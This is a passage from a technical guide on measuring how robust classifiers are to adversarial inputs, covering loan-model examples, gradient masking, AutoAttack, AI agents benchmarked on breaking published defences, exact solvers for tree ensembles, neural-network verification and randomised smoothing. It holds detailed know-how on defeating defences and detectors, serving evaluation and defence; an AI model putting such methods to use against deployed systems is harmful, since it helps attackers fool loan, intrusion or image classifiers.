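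Real improvement also takes time. Freiesleben notes that an applicant who works for years to raise her salary may be rejected anyway, because she is now older or the bank uses a different model. Before counting such a change as improvement, a tester should update the other features that would change in that time and query the model again.

### Sorting the results of a search

A tester can sort the results into deceptions, justified changes and undecidable cases. The order of the checks matters because the first ones are cheap:

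1. Confirm that the altered input obeys the threat model and that the model's decision really changes.
2. Check whether the original decision was right. If the bank wrongly denied a good applicant, a nearby approval may simply correct the mistake.
3. Return any features that don't affect the true outcome to their original values and query the model again.
4. Find the true label of the altered input, meaning the decision that it ought to receive.
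5. Ask whether the attacker could submit the input without its being true.

The third step takes one extra query. Suppose a search raises income by 0.2 and adds one pet, and the application is approved with a score of 0.2. Querying the model again without the pet gives a score of −0.4, and the bank denies the application. If getting a pet has no effect on repayment, both applications should get the same answer, so at least one of the model's answers is wrong. The true label shows which.

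The result is a deception if the new decision is wrong. It is also a deception if the new decision would be right for someone whose data were true, but the attacker can falsify the data. The change is justified if the new decision is right and the attacker could submit the data only if they were true. If the tester can't determine whether the new decision is right, the result is undecidable, unless the tester already knows that the attacker's data would be false and that the original decision was right.

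The true label can come from people, records or knowledge of causes. For images, people are usually the best source. The tester can show several people the altered image without the original or the model's answer. If they disagree, the image may have no true label. Freiesleben allows for this and for inputs too unrealistic to have a correct answer. The model can't misclassify such an input under his definition, so it belongs with the undecidable cases.

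A loan form doesn't show whether the applicant will repay, so the tester needs records of similar borrowers, which a bank has only for people it approved. Browne and Swift go further and say that when a prediction decides who gets a loan, a job or bail, no truth exists independent of that decision. This seems too strong for loans, because a bank could approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally deny and see who repays, or use records from a more lenient lender. Their objection is harder to answer for hiring, where people may disagree about who the best candidate was.

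Even good records may not be enough, because the smallest changes are the hardest to judge. Suppose the bank wants a 90% chance of repayment, and applicants like the one at (0, 0) repay 87% of the time. The search moves the applicant just across the boundary, where the true chance may be close to 90%. Telling 87% from 90% with reasonable confidence would take about 400 records of borrowers with nearly the same values. A tester who can't get that many could move the applicant a little farther past the boundary, where the right answer may be clearer, and report the larger distance.

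Knowledge of causes can settle some cases without such records. Freiesleben suggests treating an adversarial example as a small change to causally irrelevant features that changes the decision unjustly. A complete causal model is very hard to obtain, but he thinks partial knowledge may often be enough. A tester who knows only that getting a pet doesn't help anyone repay a loan can judge the case of the applicant with two invented pets. The approach suits images less well, since a single pixel rarely causes anything that matters to the label.

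A tester should keep the undecidable cases in the count. Suppose that out of 100 changed decisions, 20 are deceptions, 50 are justified and 30 are undecidable. The share of deceptions could then be anywhere from 20% to 50%. Leaving out the undecidable cases would give a single figure, 29%, which is accurate only if deceptions are as common among those cases as among the rest.

### Changes to images that people can recognise

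With an ordinary image network, it is often easy to tell a deception from a justified change. The altered picture looks like the original with faint noise, and people still give it the original label, so the changed decision is a deception. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, 2023) describes how attacks on robust networks, which are trained on attacked images, tend to produce meaningful changes instead. For example, a 3 might gain the strokes that turn it into an 8. If people also read the result as an 8, the new decision is justified.

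This matters for the dispute over definitions because the same kind of search produces noise on an ordinary network and a recognisable change on a robustly trained one. Both networks receive the same pixels, so neither a poor choice of distance nor the lack of meaning in single pixels can fully explain why attacks on ordinary networks look meaningless. Browne and Swift, who look to a network's internal features for a solution, could reply that robust training brings those features closer to human concepts.

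Freiesleben doubted that a better distance measure would get rid of most adversarial examples, though he left the question open. He suspected that ordinary networks haven't learned the robust concepts people use to tell objects apart. The recognisable changes support this view, and they fit the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that networks use predictive patterns which people ignore. The noise found on an ordinary network may therefore faithfully explain its decision, even though people can't make sense of it.

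People still need to label the results from robust networks. A visible change can leave a digit halfway between a 3 and an 8, or the network can switch to "8" while everyone still reads a 3.

Jeanneret obtains recognisable changes without retraining the classifier. The method passes the attack through a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to avoid changes that look like noise or fall outside the range of natural images. This helps explain what an ordinary network responds to, but is less useful for finding its minimal distance. An attacker can use the small, noisy changes that the diffusion model removes, so the nearest deception may be much closer to the original image than the one this method returns.

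## Checking that the search was strong enough

Jeanneret's method skips the nearest deceptions on purpose, but other searches miss them by accident. The tester then sees a large distance or no result, just as with a robust model, so a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while its designers have to show that no attack can work. A tester can't run every possible attack, but can check the ones they did run for signs of failure.

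### Gradient masking

The best-known way for a search to fail is gradient masking, where the model's gradients don't help an attack find adversarial examples even though close ones exist.

Suppose the bank converts its score into a probability of approval:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−1000 · score))

The masked classifier approves when the probability is above one half, so every decision is the same as before. The applicant at (0, 0) has a score of −1 and a probability of about e^(−1000), which an ordinary computer stores as exactly zero. The computed gradient is also zero, so a gradient attack on this probability never moves. The nearest point on the boundary is still 0.2 away. Masking doesn't affect searches that use only labels, because it doesn't change the labels. A tester who bisects along the income axis using labels still finds the boundary at 0.333.

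Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the design of a defence can cause masking, and give a remedy for each:

- Shattered gradients come from numerical errors or from steps such as rounding, which have no useful derivative. The tester runs the model unchanged but calculates the gradient as if a smooth approximation had replaced the step.
- Stochastic gradients come from random changes to the input or the network. The tester averages the gradient over many random draws.
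- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long chains of computation. The tester rewrites the search in terms of other variables, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain.

If the bank rounds income to whole thousands before scoring it, a tiny change in income usually doesn't change the score, so the gradient for income is zero. The tester can keep the rounding when querying the model but ignore it when choosing which direction to search.

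### Published defences that failed

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers had claimed that these held against attackers with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of them completely and one partly. The other two trained the network on attacked images. With one of these, by Madry and colleagues, the network still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

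Designers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are built for a particular defence. Almost none did this in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got round all 13 of the recent defences they took from leading conferences (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Many designers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence.

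One of the 13, k-winners-take-all by Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Changing an image by less than 0.1% can change which outputs are kept. The scores then jump, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the scores slightly farther away. Xiao and colleagues reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version also trained on attacked images.

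Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of each image at each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.16%. The attack took about two million gradient computations per image, but it showed that training on attacked images worked better without the extra layer.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that didn't depend on the skill of whoever ran it. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD, the usual gradient attack, that halve their step length when progress stalls. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that fools the network. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the model's scores. AutoAttack found lower accuracy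 than the designers had reported for 48 of 49 published networks, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of the networks.

Four of the CIFAR-10 networks show why one attack isn't enough. They come from Madry, Atzmon, Xiao and Pang, each with colleagues. The attacker could change each pixel by about 8/255, and the table gives the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly.

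| Network | No attack | PGD, usual objective | PGD, new objective | FAB | Square | All four combined | Designers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

On the Madry network, the three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other. On the Atzmon network, PGD with its usual objective barely works because the scores are so large that the gradient rounds to zero, as with the bank's probability formula. Croce and Hein found that dividing the scores by a constant made this attack much more effective.

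The new objective removes the problem by dividing the gap between the top two scores by the gap between the first and third. Scores of 10, 7 and 4 give 3/6, or 0.5, and multiplying all three by 100 still gives 0.5. A loan model with two classes has no third score, so its tester would have to attack the raw score instead.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, and results on the k-winners networks support that modest claim. One of these networks kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Tramèr and colleagues reduced another network's accuracy to 0.16% with an attack designed for it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how RobustBench, a public leaderboard, allows for such cases by listing each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy known from any attack.

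### Six checks, in order

One way to check the search is to remove the limit on how much it can change an input. Its success rate should then approach 100%, because it can replace the input with a completely different one. If some attacks still fail, the search is at fault. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence by Li and colleagues that resisted some attacks on handwritten digits even when each pixel could change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change that large can turn every digit into the same grey square, and no classifier can label all those identical squares correctly.

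This check is only useful for searches that start from the original input. The Boundary Attack starts from an input that already gets the wanted decision, so it passes automatically. For tabular data, the tester also has to remove the limits on which features can change. Otherwise there may be no allowed row with a different decision, and even a perfect search would fail.

The tester can check the search by increasing the attacker's budget step by step, allowing larger changes or more queries. Success shouldn't fall, since everything that worked before is still allowed. If it does, the search is missing successful changes in the larger space. Each run should start from scratch, because carrying over earlier successes would hide the problem. Afterwards, the tester can combine the runs and keep the best result for each input.

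A search may also be too short if its success rate is still rising when it stops. Simonetto and colleagues' botnet detector seemed 94% robust after 100 rounds of search but 0% robust after 1,000. A success rate that has levelled off doesn't prove that the search was strong enough, since PGD with a fixed step length often stops improving after a few steps even when a better answer exists. When Tramèr and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on the k-winners network for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the designers' tests, the objective kept jumping up and down, and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples mostly by chance.

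**Comparing attacks with different access.** Anyone with the model's parameters can also run a label-only attack, so full access can't be a disadvantage. If an attack with less access succeeds more often, the full-access attack is failing. In the Xiao row of the table, Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduces accuracy to 20.4%, while the best gradient attack reduces it only to 32.3%. Athalye and colleagues add two similar signs of failure. One is that a single gradient step works better than many, and the other is that 100,000 random changes find a deception where the gradient attack found none.

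The comparison should use attacks that query the model itself. Xiao and colleagues instead used attacks prepared on a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest available without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

Repeating a random search can show that it missed the minimum. If two runs find the boundary at distances of 0.28 and 0.21 from the same applicant, the first missed the minimum and the second may have too. Tramèr and colleagues say that repeating an attack from new starting points often lowers the attacked model's accuracy by 10% or more.

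The tester should also send the same unchanged input several times. Li and colleagues' defence uses random numbers each time it classifies an image, and it misclassified ordinary digits 5% to 10% of the time. At 5%, an attacker who keeps resubmitting the same unaltered image has a better than even chance of getting an error within 14 tries. If attackers can retry, averaging results over runs makes such a model look safer than it is.

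**The search can be tested on a small model with a known answer.** The loan model is a convenient first test because its minimal distance is 0.2. For small neural networks, an exact solver can find the minimum, and Pal and colleagues checked DASH this way. If the search returns a longer distance than the minimum, the search is weak. If it returns a shorter one, the code contains a mistake or the two programs are using different rules.

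A proven limit can serve the same purpose on a larger model. One digit network in Croce and Hein's tests was proven to have a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it missed deceptions on at most 0.64% of the images. But a search that does well on one network can still fail on another, particularly one that masks its gradients.

The tester should adapt the attack to the defence by finding out how the defence affects a standard attack, then designing one that avoids that effect. Roth and colleagues' detector adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the classifier's scores shift suspiciously. Attacks that search for the smallest change stop beside the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the decision. PGD goes well past the boundary and produces unusually confident answers. Both kinds of attack stand out, and the detector's designers reported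 catching 71.4% of attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught 17% of these altered images. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none, although it still flagged some ordinary images. A bank could have a similar defence, such as sending every approval with a score below 2 to staff. The applicant at (0, 0) would then need three more points instead of one, and the distance to report would be 0.6 rather than 0.2.

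An outsider who sees only the labels can do the first, second and fourth checks on the real system. The third and fifth need another model with known parameters, and the sixth needs at least a good guess about what the defence does. Passing all six doesn't prove that the search was strong. Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs may not cover every case of masking, but it became common to treat them as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of the signs and still appear robust because its gradients are masked.

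### Comparing the attack with random noise

A high success rate can also be misleading, because if almost any change of a given size alters the decision, the attack will succeed even if its search is useless. Nassiri and colleagues therefore compared their attack on network-intrusion detectors against random noise, with the same limit on how much each feature could change.

They tested two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, and XGBoost, a conventional model built from decision trees. For each model, they trained a small neural network to imitate its probabilities, ran a 50-step gradient attack on this copy, and sent the altered rows to the real model. They attacked only rows the model had classified correctly, and repeated each test five times. Two of their checks came out well. The models always gave the same answer to an unchanged row, and the copies agreed with the originals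 on 98% to 99% of ordinary rows.

The result is the attack's success rate minus that of the noise. On CIC-IDS2017, a set of network-traffic records, the largest gap for TabPFN-2.5 was 38 percentage points, when each feature could change by at most 0.2 standard deviations. This model has weak directions that noise tends to miss, so testing with noise alone would make it look much safer than it is.

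TabICL gave a different result on the same data. The gap between the attack's success rate and that of random noise was 0.351 at a limit of 0.05, but only 0.006 at 0.5. At the larger limit, TabICL is sensitive to changes in general and an attacker hardly needs to search, so the high success rate, though real, doesn't show that the search was strong.

The loan model behaves similarly. With a limit of 0.2 on each feature, the best change always gets the applicant at (0, 0) approved, while uniform random noise does so about 4% of the time. With a limit of 2, noise alone works 44% of the time.

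A small gap between the success rates of the attack and of noise can also mean that both fail, so the tester needs the two rates as well as the difference. On N-BaIoT, which contains traffic from household devices infected by botnets, TabICL's gap was 0.001 at a limit of 0.05 and 0.514 at 0.5. For XGBoost on the same data, the success rates at 0.5 were 64.7% for the attack and 26.1% for noise.

The noise in these tests was somewhat weaker than "equal budget" suggests. Nassiri and colleagues chose each feature's change uniformly at random from the permitted range, so the typical change was about 58% of the limit. Gradient attacks of this kind tend to push features to the limit. Part of the gap between the attacks and the noise may therefore come from the size of the changes rather than their direction. Moving every feature by the full limit, up or down at random, would be a stricter control.

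The altered rows may not be traffic that anyone could send, so the gaps are evidence about the models' boundaries, not about how easily an intruder could get past a working detector. Nassiri and colleagues add that a limit of 0.5 may be unrealistic for some features.

### How far AI agents can do the checking

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how far that holds for language-model agents, which can read files, write code and run it. They began with 612,495 research papers, narrowed them to 211 varied defences with public code, and got the code from 46 papers running, which gave them 51 real-world implementations. They added 24 tidy versions of published defences from a Google self-study course.

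An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a set limit. It succeeds if the model's accuracy on them is less than half its original accuracy. The agent follows the same four steps a human expert would: run the model, make it differentiable, try one gradient step, then try many.

In the first version of the benchmark, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. One gradient step worked on 13, and the full attack succeeded on 11. So 29 of its 40 failures happened before it began attacking the defence. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the remedy when the gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction.

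The scores had improved by July 2025, when Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*.

| Agent | Exercise defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March version) | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Agents' results depend heavily on how tidy the code is, so results on exercises are a poor guide to real software. Agents' successes on real code show that they can automate part of the work. These successes don't fully refute Tramèr and colleagues, because many defences can be broken by standard searches that need no gradients and no adaptation, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge.

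These scores are more than a year old, and agents have probably improved a good deal since. Two results suggest this, though both concern attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attack algorithms that beat more than 30 published ones, but they did much worse without a library of earlier methods. In *AutoDojo* (2026), automatically adapted attacks got through four of five defences that had withstood a fixed attack.

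Running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the March 2025 tests, so a tester has little reason not to try one. If the agent succeeds with altered inputs that obey the threat model, the defence has failed. If the agent fails, the tester should read its log before drawing any conclusion, because it may never have got the model to run.

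## Proving that no small change alters the decision

A tester whose searches pass every check still can't rule out a closer deception that all of them missed. That takes a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within a stated size changes the decision on a given input. Searches bound the minimal distance from above, and certificates bound it from below:

certified distance ≤ minimal distance ≤ distance of the nearest deception found

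Suppose a tester proves that no change of up to 0.15 gets an applicant approved, and finds a change of 0.21 that does. The minimal distance is then more than 0.15 and at most 0.21. A better search may lower the upper bound, and a better proof may raise the lower one. Exact methods find the minimal distance itself if they finish.

A certified decision can still be wrong, since a mistaken denial can be as stable as a correct one. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which they have proved that no small change alters the decision. True robust accuracy is at least this high.

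### Solving a tree ensemble exactly

Many models for tabular data are tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed threshold. Changing a person's income without crossing a threshold never changes the decision, so the tester has only a finite number of cases to check.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, write the search as an integer program, which minimises a quantity subject to linear constraints on variables, some of which must be whole numbers. A solver finds the best combination of values and proves that no better one exists.

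Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with one small decision tree. The tree approves anyone with an income of at least 0.4, and anyone with a lower income whose debt is under −0.3. The applicant is again at (0, 0), and the distance is the sum of the absolute changes in income and debt.

Each split gets a variable that is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Here p₁ stands for "income is below 0.4" and p₂ for "debt is below −0.3". Each leaf (an end point of the tree) also gets a variable, which is 1 if the applicant ends up there. Let ℓ₁ be the leaf for low income and low debt, ℓ₂ the leaf for low income and higher debt, and ℓ₃ the leaf for high income. The approving leaves score +1 and the denying leaf scores −1. The program is then

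minimise 0.4(1 − p₁) + 0.3p₂

subject to

ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ = p₁ = 1 − ℓ₃

ℓ₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − ℓ₂

ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ > 0

The first two constraints make the leaf agree with the splits, and the last requires an approval. With two splits, the whole search fits in a table.

| p₁ | p₂ | What the applicant changes | Sum of changes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | nothing | 0 | deny |
| 1 | 1 | debt | 0.3 | approve |
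| 0 | 0 | income | 0.4 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | both | 0.7 | approve |

The table covers every case, so it proves that the minimal distance is 0.3 (strictly, debt has to fall slightly further). If the bank verifies debt, the tester adds the constraint p₂ = 0 and the minimal distance becomes 0.4. If the bank also verifies income, the program has no solution. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that no adversarial example then exists, which a failed heuristic search cannot establish. The same program can minimise any linear cost, so a tester could replace the distances with prices in euros.

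For an ensemble, the last constraint adds up the leaf scores of all the trees. A hundred trees with five levels each can have 3,100 splits, too many for a table. Solvers avoid checking most combinations by computing a lower bound on the distance for a whole group at once. In the small tree, a solver that has found a counterfactual at distance 0.3 can skip every case with a higher income, because these are all at least 0.4 away.

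This doesn't always save enough work. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a tree ensemble ever gives the other answer is NP-complete, so some ensembles will probably take any solver too long. Their own solver was still running after a day on an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees trained on altered digits.

### How long exact search takes on trees

The number of variables depends heavily on how the tester writes the program. In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, Parmentier and Vidal (2021) use one yes-or-no variable per level of each tree to record whether the applicant goes left or right there. The ensemble of a hundred trees then needs 500 variables, whereas Kantchelian's version may need one for each of the 3,100 splits. Parmentier and Vidal report proven optimal answers within seconds for ensembles of hundreds of trees on data with more than fifty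 features.

Khouna compared this program with a newer one whose constraint-programming solver works directly with the intervals between thresholds. On ten datasets, with 100 trees of depth five and a limit of 900 seconds, both solved more than 99% of the searches. For random forests that average their trees' probabilities, the newer program's median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across the datasets, and the older one's from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds.

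If either solver runs out of time, it returns the best input it has found and a lower bound on the minimal distance, so the tester knows the largest possible difference between the distance found and the minimum. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) does most of the computation in advance. It converts the ensemble into a set of boxes, each with a single decision, and indexes them. Finding the nearest box with a different decision is then fast enough for interactive use.

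A tester who has the parameters of an ordinary tree ensemble therefore has little reason to settle for a heuristic distance. But the exact distance also depends on which inputs are allowed. Khouna tested the nearest counterfactuals with an isolation forest, a model that detects unusual rows, and between 18% and 96% passed, depending on the dataset. Adding this outlier check to the program raised the share to 100%, with median times of 9 to 43 seconds for the newer program. If a bank rejects unusual applications, leaving out the check would make its model look easier to fool than it is.

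Exact distances also make comparisons between models fairer, but only if every model has one. Kantchelian and colleagues measured seven models on 100 images of handwritten 2s and 6s. The boosted trees and the random forest misclassified at most 0.25% of test images, yet they could be fooled with the smallest changes under all four distance measures. The team had only heuristic distances for the neural network and one other model. These distances may be too long, which could partly explain why those two models seemed harder to fool than the trees. The linear models had exact distances and were still harder to fool than the trees.

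### Bounding a neural network layer by layer

Because a neural network has no thresholds to list, a verifier checks whether any input within a given distance of the original can change the decision. It works through the network layer by layer, computing bounds on what each layer can output across the whole set of allowed inputs.

Consider a network with one input, u, and two hidden units. Each unit passes on a positive value and turns a negative one into zero:

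score = max(0, 4u) + max(0, −4u) − 1

At u = 0 the score is −1, a denial. The tester wants to prove that changing u by up to 0.2 never leads to an approval. Within that range, 4u lies between −0.8 and 0.8, so each of the two units outputs at most 0.8. Adding both maximums to −1 gives an upper bound of 0.6 on the score. This is above zero, so the proof fails.

The bound is too loose because it adds two maximums that can't occur together. The tester can fix this by splitting the proof into cases. If u is positive or zero, the second unit outputs zero and the score is at most 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. If u is negative, the first unit outputs zero and the same bound applies. Both cases end in a denial, which completes the proof. Splitting lets these bounds certify every change below 0.25, the true minimal distance, instead of only those below 0.125.

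Each unit whose input could be positive or negative may need to be split, and every split can double the number of cases. Thirty such units could produce over a billion. Verifiers therefore try to get better bounds before they split. When z lies between −0.8 and 0.8, max(0, z) is never more than the straight line (z + 0.8)/2. Using this line for both units gives

(4u + 0.8)/2 + (−4u + 0.8)/2 − 1 = −0.2

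The u terms cancel, and the proof succeeds without any splitting.

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN combines the two ideas. It computes lines of this kind for the whole network on a graphics processor and adjusts their slopes to tighten the bounds. If the result is still inconclusive, it splits an uncertain unit into cases, computes new bounds for each case and repeats. This procedure, called branch and bound, ends when the verifier has proved every case, finds an input that changes the decision, or runs out of time.

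A tester can find the minimal distance by bisection, checking at each step whether any change within a given distance alters the decision. An exact solver can also search for the minimum directly, but this is slow even for small networks. Pal and colleagues gave exact solvers 60 seconds per case on networks with 2, 4 or 8 layers of 64 units. The solvers proved a minimum in 3,448 of the 5,400 cases, or 64%.

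### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Alpha-beta-CROWN won the main track of the 2026 verification competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%, proving that the property held in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 questions settled. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

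The networks had from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Average time limits ranged from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to 20 minutes for VGG-16, the largest image network. The overall share of 94% is weak evidence about large networks, because nearly a third of the questions concerned sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and only 18 concerned VGG-16. On two image networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 80% of the questions within 100 seconds each. Its developers had proposed these questions and left out images that a simpler method could verify, so it would probably settle a larger share of questions about ordinary test images.

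SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of how much branch and bound adds. It runs a gradient attack, then computes line-based bounds once, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. The lack of splitting probably explains much of the difference in proofs, though SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. Eight of the 13 tools gave an incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once, and alpha-beta-CROWN did so once. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its calculations, so its decision on an input very close to the boundary may differ from the proved one. The organisers hope that verifiers will eventually have to output proofs that another program can check.

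The competition report also gives certified accuracies for six image networks trained with methods that make proofs easier. The limit on changes applies to each pixel value, and alpha-beta-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image to test 10,000 images on each network.

| Data | Limit | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
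| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The undecided images can change which network looks better. At a limit of 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide one's. But if every undecided image is robust, the wide network reaches 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. Ranking the two by certified accuracy might therefore reflect how easy each network is to verify rather than how robust it is.

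The table also shows how much accuracy networks lose in gaining these guarantees. Networks built to withstand changes of 8/255 misclassify more than 40% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and a bank might reasonably prefer a more accurate model without a proof.

### Randomised smoothing

Verifiers and integer programs need the model's parameters, which an outside auditor doesn't have. Randomised smoothing needs only labels. It builds a new classifier around the old one and proves a limit for the new one:

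1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every feature, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Query the model on each copy and take the most common answer as the smoothed classifier's decision.
3. Query a fresh, larger set of noisy copies and count how many get that answer. From this share, calculate a lower confidence bound p on the true probability of the answer.
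4. If p is above one half, certify the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a bell curve has a share p of its area. With noise of 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.9, it equals 1.28, so

R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64

No change with a Euclidean length below 0.64 can then alter the smoothed classifier's decision.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved this formula in 2019. Their proof finds the easiest model to fool among all those that deny noisy copies of the input with probability p. That model has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Because noisy copies fall on the "deny" side with probability p, the boundary must lie σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from the input. If the attacker moves the input by less than that, the model still denies more than half of the noisy copies. Every other model with the same p is at least as hard to fool, so the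 radius holds for all of them, and the tester doesn't need to know how the model works inside.

The original loan model has a flat boundary, so smoothing should recover its minimal distance of 0.2. With noise of 0.5, the bank denies 65.5% of noisy copies of the applicant at (0, 0), which gives a radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.655) = 0.2. But the tester has to estimate that percentage, and at 99.9% confidence would typically certify a radius of about 0.14 with 1,000 queries and about 0.19 with 100,000.

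Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies for each certificate and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. At 100 queries a second, this takes about 17 minutes per input. On a system that allows 1,000 queries a day, it takes 100 days. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, because the tester can't rule out that a small fraction of other noisy copies would get a different one. More noise raises this limit but makes the copies harder to classify.

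The certificate guarantees only the smoothed classifier's decision, not the original network's. Suppose the bank's network denies everyone near (0, 0) except in a tiny region around (0.05, −0.05), where it approves. Few noisy copies land in that region, so the smoothed classifier denies applicants there and may have a large certified radius. But the original network still approves an applicant who submits (0.05, −0.05). An auditor's certificate therefore protects the bank only if the bank decides by majority vote over noisy copies, which requires many queries per decision. Adding noise also works better for images than for loan forms, where a field such as employment type can't take a value of 0.3.

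On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% for changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before a standard network classified each copy. No layer-by-layer verifier comes close to that on networks of this size. However, a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image alters each value by only a third of one brightness level out of 255.

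### Estimates that resemble proofs

Some methods estimate a lower bound without proving one. The best known is CLEVER, which Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018. It starts from a valid argument: a score can't reach the boundary sooner than its steepest nearby slope allows, so

minimal distance ≥ missing score / largest gradient length nearby

In the loan model, the gradient has length 5 everywhere and the missing score is 1, which gives the correct 0.2.

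A neural network's gradient varies from point to point, and finding its largest length is as hard as verification, so CLEVER estimates that length by sampling. It computes the gradient at random points around the input and records the largest length in each batch of 1,024 points. After up to 500 batches, it fits a distribution from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, to the recorded lengths. It then uses the distribution's upper end point as the largest gradient length.

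CLEVER estimates the slope from samples, which allows it to score networks that were far too large for the verifiers of the time. But if the samples miss a small, steep region, the estimated slope is too low and the estimated distance too high. The "lower bound" may then exceed the true minimal distance, with no sign of the error in the calculation.

Ian Goodfellow objected in 2018 that gradient masking causes this error, just as it makes attacks fail. His example was a network that rounds its input. If the bank rounds both income and debt before scoring them, every gradient that CLEVER samples is zero. Dividing the missing score by zero gives an infinite distance, which CLEVER caps at its sampling radius. With a sampling radius of 5, the applicant at (0, 0) would appear to be 5 from the boundary, about 25 times the true distance.

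Weng and colleagues replied that their theory assumes the score has no jumps, whereas rounding creates them, and that CLEVER is meant for people who can see the network. They then extended CLEVER to handle rounding and similar steps, using the smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues had used in attacks, and tested the extension on a 121-layer ImageNet network.

The extension handles Goodfellow's example only because the tester knows where the rounding happens. If masking arises somewhere unexpected, CLEVER can still overestimate the minimal distance, as an attack would. A tester can use CLEVER to decide which inputs to search for longer, but shouldn't record its score as the lower limit on that distance.

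## Scoring and reporting a model's robustness

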